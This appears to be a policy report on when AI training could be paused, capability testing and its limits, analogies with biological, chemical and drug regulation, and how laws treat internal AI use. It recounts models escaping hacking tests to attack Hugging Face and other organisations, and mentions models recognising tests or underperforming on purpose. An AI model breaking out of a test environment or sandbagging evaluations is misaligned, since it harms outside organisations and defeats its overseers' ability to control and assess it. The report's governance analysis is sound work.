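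OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for a definitive test, which considerably shortens the delay before training stops. But it decided for itself how long to pause, and GPT-6 Astra came out about a month later. The episode shows that a leading developer can interrupt training in the middle of a race without giving up the model.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it works, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring is much faster than testing a checkpoint, but it reveals only abilities that the model happens to use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

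Google DeepMind's framework began with a testing schedule much like Anthropic's. In May 2024 the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions. The September 2025 version of the framework focuses on reviews before release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use.

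### How much a passed test proves

Suppose Osprey's copy from day 40 can already break into the practice network in 5% of attempts. Testers who try once will probably record a failure. An attacker who can try 50 times has a

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

chance of at least one success. This is elicitation in its simplest form, and some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 lacked it.

Other techniques change the model's abilities more. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques including better prompts, tools and light fine-tuning, and estimated in 2023 that most improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some improved scores more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

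A single missed technique can therefore use up most of a sixfold buffer. If Osprey passes its test on day 22 but the testers have missed a technique worth a factor of five, it will be dangerous in the hands of somebody who knows that technique once it has used 1.2 times as much compute, on about day 27 rather than day 135.

Post-training causes a similar problem for tests during pre-training. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and testers cannot reproduce months of such work by adapting a checkpoint for a few days. A checkpoint that fails a hacking test may therefore still become a finished model that passes it. Testers can raise the checkpoint's score with better tools or extra training, but they are then estimating what the final model will do, and that estimate is about as uncertain as a forecast made before the run.

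Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, warned in early 2025 that evaluations were not mature enough for "if-then commitments", which are companies' promises to act, for example by pausing, once a model reaches a certain capability. It wanted tests hard enough to show that a model is dangerous, since most existing tests could only suggest that it was not. Such tests would be especially useful for halting training, because a company is more likely to abandon an expensive run if the model has broken into a realistic network than if testers cannot rule out that it could.

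### Training without an end

Suppose a law requires a full test "when training ends". A developer finishes pre-training a model on day 90 and reinforcement learning on day 130, releases it on day 150, and then improves it with monthly updates. A test on day 90 would miss the effects of reinforcement learning, and even a test on day 130 would miss those of the updates.

This is now the normal way to develop a model. OpenAI said it was using more automated tests partly because it could improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". The weights do not even have to change, as Heron's new scaffold showed.

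A law could instead require a new test only when an update adds at least a set amount, such as three points on some index. The developer could then make ten updates of two points each and add 20 points without a test. Legislators can prevent this by measuring every change from the last tested version, so that the second update would bring the total to four points and require a test. For its extra reports, Anthropic similarly compares a new model with those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, not just with the previous version. But someone still has to run a quick test after each update to measure the points it added. Tests at fixed intervals are also needed to catch improvements in tools that outsiders make.

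### Permission one stage at a time

A law could also make stopping the default. Under staged permission, a developer may train only as far as the next gate, and the model must pass a test before training continues. If the result is late or unclear, training stays stopped.

With a gate every ten days, Osprey would still cross the limit on day 41 and continue to day 50, but it would not train during the seven days of testing, so the buffer could shrink from 17 days of progress to ten. But the developer would wait seven days at each of eight gates, and the 90-day run would take 146 days. If its chips cost $10 million a day, the 56 days of waiting would add $560 million to the cost of a $900 million run, minus whatever the developer could earn by using the chips for something else.

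Quick tests would make this cheaper. Suppose a half-day test at each gate shows whether Osprey is near the warning line, and only two gates require the full seven-day test. The run would then stop for a total of 18 days, costing $180 million. But a quick test might miss an ability that the full test would have found.

Loss would be even easier to measure, because engineers can calculate it during pre-training without first adapting the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers use loss for shared safety standards (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Under this proposal, developers would promise not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Such limits depend on what the developer has learned about oversight as well as on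 what the model can do.

Loss has serious weaknesses as a measure for limiting training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would not have applied to the training that OpenAI paused in August. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any limit. A common unit, such as loss per character, could correct for this.

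Deliberate evasion would be harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development.

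The pressure to let a run continue past a gate grows as training proceeds, whatever the gate measures. Suppose Osprey would cost $900 million to train and be worth $2 billion to its developer once finished. Cancelling before training starts would mean giving up $1.1 billion in profit. By day 80, the developer has spent $800 million and needs only another $100 million to finish, so cancelling would mean giving up $1.9 billion. A dangerous ability is also most likely to appear at the late gates, when this pressure is greatest.

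A developer that halts training can keep the checkpoint and resume once its safeguards are ready. Delay still hurts a developer when competitors are close. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wants the industry to slow down. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both Anthropic's delay and the long hold on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run affected training that had not yet begun, when waiting does the least harm.

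Davidson wants a responsible outside organisation to approve decisions to advance capabilities rapidly, partly to reassure competitors that nobody is racing ahead, but would let a developer exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A government could remove that exception within its borders by applying the same gates to every developer. Amodei now supports state powers to block training at capability thresholds. The inspector at the gate would have no stake in the $1.9 billion, but would still depend on the developer for the checkpoint, the computing power and much of the expertise needed to test it.

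## How do other fields forbid making something before its properties are known?

Rules on virus research, chemical weapons and new drugs rely on what people can know early instead of a test on the finished product. Virologists cannot measure how easily an altered virus spreads until they have made it, so US officials apply the rules about which viruses they may make using what experts expect an experiment to produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended purpose, and drug regulators require results from animals before people take a new drug.

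### Experiments judged by their likely results

In 2012, scientists published experiments that made a deadly pathogen spread more easily. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, those papers led the US government to write rules for such work, often called gain-of-function research.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) is the most developed version. It covered two categories of federally funded research. Category 1 was work with listed dangerous agents that could lead to any of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment. Category 2 was work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, where the outcomes included easier spread between people. An experiment came under the rules if its outcome was "reasonably anticipated" and could pose a serious threat. "Reasonably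 anticipated" meant that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident, but outcomes they thought possible but highly unlikely did not count.

The lead scientist made the first prediction. A committee at the scientist's institution checked it, weighed the risks and benefits, and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency then reviewed their work, and a Category 1 experiment could not start until the agency approved the plan. Category 2 proposals also went to a panel at the responsible government department. Small differences could decide whether an experiment fell into Category 2. For example, Texas Tech University told its researchers that tests of antiviral drugs on common human viruses were outside Category 2, unless the researchers could reasonably expect a drug-resistant strain to become an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

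In the earlier example, a similar rule for AI would have stopped the developer that a $10 billion fine did not deter, because its 20% chance of crossing the line was not trivial.

Officials had used much the same standard for years, and one grant shows how it can fail. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, China, on altered bat coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, decided in advance that the special rules did not apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it told EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also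 said that these viruses were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have become it. NIH had made a prediction and set a reporting threshold, but it depended on EcoHealth to report when an experiment had crossed that threshold.

### What replaced the 2024 policy

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 5 May, directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took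 more than 14 months.

Each text describes differently how a dangerous outcome brings research under the rule:

| Text | Link between the research and the outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy | Experts expect it with a non-trivial likelihood | Review, and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2025 order | Researchers seek it or achieve it | Suspension of federal funding |
| 2026 policy, banned research | Researchers seek it or achieve it, or run a substantial risk of achieving it | No federal funding |
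| 2026 policy, potentially dangerous research | It could potentially happen | Federal funding only after independent review |

Read literally, the 2025 order would not cover an experiment with a likely but unintended result until that result had happened. The 2026 policy closes this gap by adding the phrase "substantial risk". It also covers any biological agent, whereas Category 1 covered only listed agents.

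Scientists who apply for federal money must now state in writing whether their proposal could produce any of seven dangerous outcomes. Independent reviewers should respond within 90 days, and each year they may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal is harmless. If research under way may meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Otherwise, the scientist and the institution can lose up to five years of federal funding for life sciences. An AI law could include a similar rule, requiring a developer whose checkpoint unexpectedly passed a hacking test to stop training that day.

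The policy does not define how large a risk must be to count as substantial, though ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency, says the policy provides a "single, clear standard". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

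The 2025 suspensions last until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews. The policy's 120-day deadline for guidance passed in November 2026, and its 180-day deadline falls in January 2027.

The prohibition covers only federally funded research, and the government says it needs new legislation to stop research without federal funding. The prohibition also exempts most purely computational work. It therefore applies to a federally funded laboratory that wants to build a virus designed by an AI model, but not to a company that trains the model to design viruses.

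### Checks on synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order the DNA they need for such experiments. A separate American policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology notes that suppliers need not screen pieces shorter than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), so somebody could split an order among several companies. A developer who spreads a training run over many small clusters of chips exploits the same kind of gap. The policy also does not cover private buyers or machines already in use.

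Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, consider synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. AI chips come from far fewer companies than synthetic DNA does, so the chips should be easier for governments to track.

### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from ever developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to make these acts crimes for their own citizens. It counts any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A government that makes chlorine to fill bombs is therefore breaking the treaty, even though a company may make chlorine to purify water.

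This ban applies before anyone has made anything. A government breaches it by starting a programme to develop a new nerve agent, even if its chemists are still planning, and nobody has to predict how toxic the agent will be.

Since purposes are easy to hide, the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold at most one tonne of these in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Governments must declare plants that make, or are due to make, more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors can visit those that exceed ten tonnes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

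Any member of the Convention can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none has ever done so. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it. MIRI's draft AI treaty instead requires its council to approve each such inspection unanimously.

By July 2023, 11 years after the last agreed deadline, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But not every member had declared all its weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the treaty's investigators later held its government responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine.

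In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so plants did not have to declare them, but the convention's purpose-based definition already prohibited them as weapons. Members added them to Schedule 1 the following year. The general definition covers new chemicals before they are listed, and the schedules give inspectors specific chemicals to count. AI rules could similarly combine a capability-based limit, which would cover unanticipated systems, with a compute threshold, which inspectors could measure.

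The inspections matter as much as the definition. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans development and production but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after signing it.

### Permission to test a drug on people

With some exceptions, such as narcotics, drug law lets chemists make a new compound without asking anyone. Before testing the compound in people, a company in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA does not object and an ethics committee has approved it. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 up to several thousand. The results of each phase help decide whether the next can go ahead.

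Congress tightened these rules in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The FDA had never approved it for sale, but a company had supplied it as an experimental drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. Restricting only sales had left those patients unprotected, and restricting only the release of AI models would similarly leave a developer free to use a dangerous model internally.

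Animal tests are poor predictors of how drugs will affect people. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they are ineffective or unsafe. Regulators can accept this because the early trials are small. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six became critically ill within hours but survived. The margin was far larger than the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once used, but it failed because human immune cells reacted in a way the animals' cells had not. European regulators then advised companies to stagger the first doses so that a similar reaction would harm one volunteer instead of six.

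### Which conditions hold for AI?

A rule about properties can govern creation, as the pathogen and chemical rules show. Drug law supports a weaker claim, that regulators can control each increase in exposure even when they predict badly. All of these rules depended on conditions that AI training meets only in part:

| Condition | Where it has helped | Does it hold for AI training? |
|---|---|---|
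| The plan shows what danger to expect | Nerve agents, many pathogen experiments | Sometimes, as when a developer trains a model to hack |
| The dangerous product has few harmless uses | Schedule 1 chemicals | No |
| Governments can track a necessary input | Chemical precursors, to some extent DNA | Yes, for the largest training runs |
| Someone can refuse money or permission | Research grants, drug trials | Only if a law requires a permit |
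| An early trial can harm only a few people | Drug trials | Not if the weights can leak |
| Competitors face the same rule | Drug companies in one market | Within one country or market |

The biggest difference from chemical weapons is that AI models are general-purpose. Developers can produce a hacking ability without intending to, because a model that learns to repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack it. A ban based on purpose would therefore miss most pre-training. It would work better for reinforcement learning, where developers choose the tasks and can foresee that rewarding a model for breaking into practice networks will teach it to hack. Companies that defend networks may also want such a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows small amounts of nerve agent for research into protection, and an AI law could similarly license a few secure developers.

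An anticipated-result standard does not depend on purpose, so it could cover pre-training, but with today's forecasts officials would have to block many harmless models to be safe. The tuberculosis projects suggest that harmless work gets blocked in biology too. Such blocking would be more disruptive in AI, because gain-of-function experiments are a small part of biology, while large general training runs are central to the leading AI companies' business.

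Critics of the comparison can also point out that anyone can copy a file of weights in minutes, whereas a government needs factories to make another thousand tonnes of sarin. If anything, easy copying strengthens the case for acting before the weights exist. It also makes AI closer to biology, since a virus copies itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) compared several safety-critical industries with AI and paid most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can be similarly fast, widespread and irreversible.

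Competition is a harder problem. Drug companies also race each other, and delays use up their patents, but none of them can skip the trials and still sell in the same market. Rival states, however, have no common regulator. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, but neither saw much military use for them, and governments expect far more from advanced AI.

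A rule could spread abroad without a treaty if foreign companies follow it to keep access to a market. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign DNA suppliers may adopt American screening standards to keep their American customers. An AI permit could influence foreign developers in the same way, but a government that trains models for its own military would not have this incentive because it has no customers.

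## Do rules on deployment cover a developer's own use of a model?

Most AI laws concern products that reach customers, so a developer can usually give its own staff a new model without permission. A drug company, by contrast, needs permission before anyone takes an experimental drug, even its own employees. Limits on training require predicting what a model will be able to do, but a ban on using a dangerous model internally would not, because the model would already exist and people could test it. Legislators have rarely proposed such a ban, and lawyers disagree about how far existing rules cover internal use.

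### Inside the company

A company's staff can use a very different model from the one its customers get, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Before release, a developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters. Its own researchers often use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful to them. The company accepts the extra risk because it knows who the users are.

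An internal model may also have far more access than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run programs on the developer's servers. An internal research system may read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and instruct other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions, so a disloyal employee could direct it towards a harmful goal, and a careless one could do so by accident.

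Outsiders see very little of how a developer uses its own model. Once the model is on sale, users report problems, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whatever the developer discloses. Before then, regulators depend on the developer's own account.

Developers can use a model internally long before they release it, and some internal models are never released. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites METR's estimate that, in early 2026, the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

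### Escapes during testing

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got past the restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which held data related to the problems they were trying to solve. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gives the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

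Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test.

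Companies run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a rule that depends on the result comes too late to prevent the model from escaping during the test. A law would need a separate rule for running the test that applies before the result is known, such as a requirement to keep the model off the internet. A compute threshold could determine which models need such precautions.

### "Own use" under the EU's AI Act

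The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which combine one or more models with other components, such as tools and an interface. Under Article 2, the Act covers developers that place systems on the EU market or put them into service there. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to the developers of models, so a company that never sells its model could argue that these duties don't apply to it.

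Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the case against this view in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), and Pistillo's chapter develops it. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. A company that gives its staff in Europe an AI coding agent therefore puts a system into service.
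3. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The developer therefore has the duties that come with the model.

Pistillo finds this persuasive because a bare model is of little use to a company. The model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code to do research or write software, and adding these turns it into a system.

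A shorter argument is that using a model in one's own business already places it on the market. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines list some use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo is more cautious about this argument because it would leave little difference between the Act's two terms.

A company that uses a system only in California does not put it into service in the EU. But Article 2 also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU, so the Act might apply if a system in California designed an experiment that the company's staff in Dublin carried out.

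If Pistillo is right, the Act could begin to apply to a model while the developer is still training it. Anthropic says it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late-stage training. Each snapshot given to staff in Europe as part of a working system could count as put into service.

### The exemptions for science and testing

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might claim this exemption for a model that helps design better AI models. Pistillo thinks such a model usually would not qualify, because the exemption requires a single purpose and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

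The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines it as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but one that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not.

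Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and the EU's data protection law treats privately funded technological development as scientific research. A discovery from pure science may also end up in the next commercial model.

Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. In Pistillo's view, this exemption ends when staff start using the model for their work, even if no customer ever uses it. It is unclear whether the exemption covers all pre-training and post-training or only some of that work.

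Suppose an American company with an office in Dublin trains a model called Harrier, which it does not intend to sell. The table compares Pistillo's reading with a narrower one that some lawyers prefer.

| What the company does | Pistillo's reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains Harrier | Partly or wholly exempt | Exempt |
| Tests its hacking ability on a closed network before anyone uses it | Exempt | Exempt |
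| Gives it to engineers in Dublin to write code | Covered | Exempt, unless the company's products depend on it or it affects people's rights |
| Uses it only in California, with no output going to Europe | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains a small model solely to study deception | Exempt | Exempt |

The two readings differ mainly over everyday work in Dublin. On either reading, the company's duties during training may depend on whether it decides months later to sell Harrier in Europe, because the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of pre-training.

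### The case for a narrower reading

*Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, says the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. It relies on another part of Recital 97, which excludes models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

This exclusion may not help the leading developers much. Amodei said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. A company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, but this becomes less plausible as they write less of the code themselves.

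Lawyers also disagree about the test escapes. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think OpenAI did have to report the breach, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The legal news service MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act could therefore apply to an escaped model, though that provision was not written for escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, partly because the Act is a product law built around the moment a product reaches the market.

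Developers often keep their most capable models for themselves, so under the narrower reading the Act would apply to a weaker model on sale but not to the stronger one that helped build it. Pistillo uses this odd result to argue for the wider reading. It is a good reason to change the law, but a court might decide that only legislators can do so.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen,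 the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests to developers covered security, including whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Officials also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

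OpenAI has reported some such incidents but not others. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and it filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report a May escape involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to report it.

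If the Commission wins a case, it could fine a company for assessing or reducing risk badly. That would give developers a reason to run safer tests, but it would not establish that a company is barred from using a model with certain abilities.

### What California and New York require

American state laws are clearer about internal use. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so developers need not publish a transparency report on a model until they release it. But Kwon and Casper found nearly identical provisions on internal use in the two laws. A large developer must:

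- explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight
- review its assessments when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally"
- send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every quarter
- state in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use

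Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 40 researchers at Harrier's developer each run 500 copies of the model day and night, while 3,000 other employees occasionally ask it to summarise a meeting. The researchers' use is probably more dangerous, but a company that counted only people could call it limited. If the developer adds a few users each week, it may never make a single decision to use the model extensively.

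The laws also let each developer decide when it has changed a model "substantially" enough to disclose more. They differ in other ways:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
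| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle the most serious risks | No |

The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

### A federal bill that waits for release

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The programme would test for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

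These risks can appear before release, and the duty to take part would probably cover a company that trained a large model just to automate its own research. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, and it defines "deploy" as giving access to the system "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban would not affect a system that never leaves the company. Harrier's developer did not want to release the model, so it could ignore the programme for years and lose only the right to release it.

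Officials can request a model's weights only if they already know that a company has a model covered by the law, and they might not know. Kwon and Casper call this requirement circular, because officials need the information to establish their authority to demand it. Unless an employee speaks up, officials may have no reason to look.

### A model that keeps changing

An assessment can also go out of date faster for an internal model than for one on sale. Customers want a product that behaves the same from week to week, but a company can change its internal tools every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then receives more training, new tools and new tasks throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

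The company may also make several versions of one model. If ten teams each adapt Harrier to their own work, the January assessment covers the version they started from but none of the ten in use. A team might instead keep the weights unchanged but give Harrier permission to start training runs, which would increase the harm it could do without improving its score on any test.

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computing power at the time of use. This works better than a fixed date, but the developer judges which changes are material. The code also ties the most detailed reports to placing a model on the market, so for an internal model the AI Office may receive only a general description of the developer's procedures.

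### What would the remedies cost?

Registration is the least burdensome remedy. Officials can use it to identify which companies to ask, but the RAISE Act's register does not list those companies' models. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also create a public register of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A more useful register would list each model above a compute threshold, including unreleased ones, along with who may use it and what it can access. Companies would object that a leak could reveal their plans to competitors.

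California and New York receive summaries that they cannot independently check. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could also hand over the underlying test results and methods. This would cost more, because officials would need secure computers and staff who could understand the material. Anyone who broke into the regulator's files might also learn which companies had the most valuable models and where their defences were weak.

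A report also needs a clear trigger. Kwon and Casper suggest rules based on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on the model's work or whether the model can reach sensitive systems. These rules match the danger well, but officials would have to trust the company's description. Kwon and Casper also mention a rule that would apply once a company's total compute for running a model passes a set limit, which would be easier to check.

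For example, legislators could let a company spend 10^24 FLOP on running a new model before a full assessment. A standard model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If Harrier has 100 billion parameters, the allowance covers

10^24 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^12 tokens,

or 5 trillion. If 3,000 employees each used 50 million tokens a day, mostly through agents, the company would reach the limit in about 33 days. With a model a tenth of the size, it would take most of a year. The limit would therefore give a definite meaning to "extensively", but it would not prevent an early accident. An agent that needed 10 million tokens to break into a network would use one five-hundred-thousandth of the allowance.

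Evaluators based inside AI companies could see the most. American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site who can follow monitoring data as it comes in. An evaluator could similarly test each new version of a model, check which systems the model can reach and read its activity records. The regulator would then no longer depend on the company's view of which changes matter.

The main difficulty is finding the people. Placing two evaluators at each of ten companies would take 20 people, more than half the number who work in the European unit that evaluates models. They would need skills that AI companies pay very well for. A company might also worry that an evaluator who had seen its methods would later join a competitor. An evaluator who depended on a company's daily cooperation might become reluctant to report that company. Rotating staff between companies would reduce that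 danger but expose each evaluator to more companies' secrets.

Registration and incident reports are worth having even without evaluators, because they cost little and give officials somewhere to start. A capability-based limit also requires someone other than the developer to test the model. For the few companies with the most capable models, resident evaluators would cost a tiny fraction of what training does. None of these remedies works without penalties. Kwon and Casper mention fines based on revenue and personal liability for executives who lie about internal systems. They consider whistleblower protection essential because insiders may be the only people who know about a violation.

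### Could any current law forbid internal use?

No law now in force clearly lets a government bar a company from using a model internally because of the model's capabilities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to assess the risk of internal use and report on it, but let the developers decide whether to use the model.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering a developer's own use. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw Harrier, which might mean taking it away from the engineers in Dublin. This interpretation is untested, and the company could still use the model in California.

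Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could also require restrictions on a model's internet access until the developer had fixed a safety problem. Pandit warned that a company might avoid further measures by saying it had shut down the model and switched to another.

The code of practice has the most direct wording on this question. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A dangerous ability could make those risks unacceptable, so the promise can restrict internal use and further training. But the code is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

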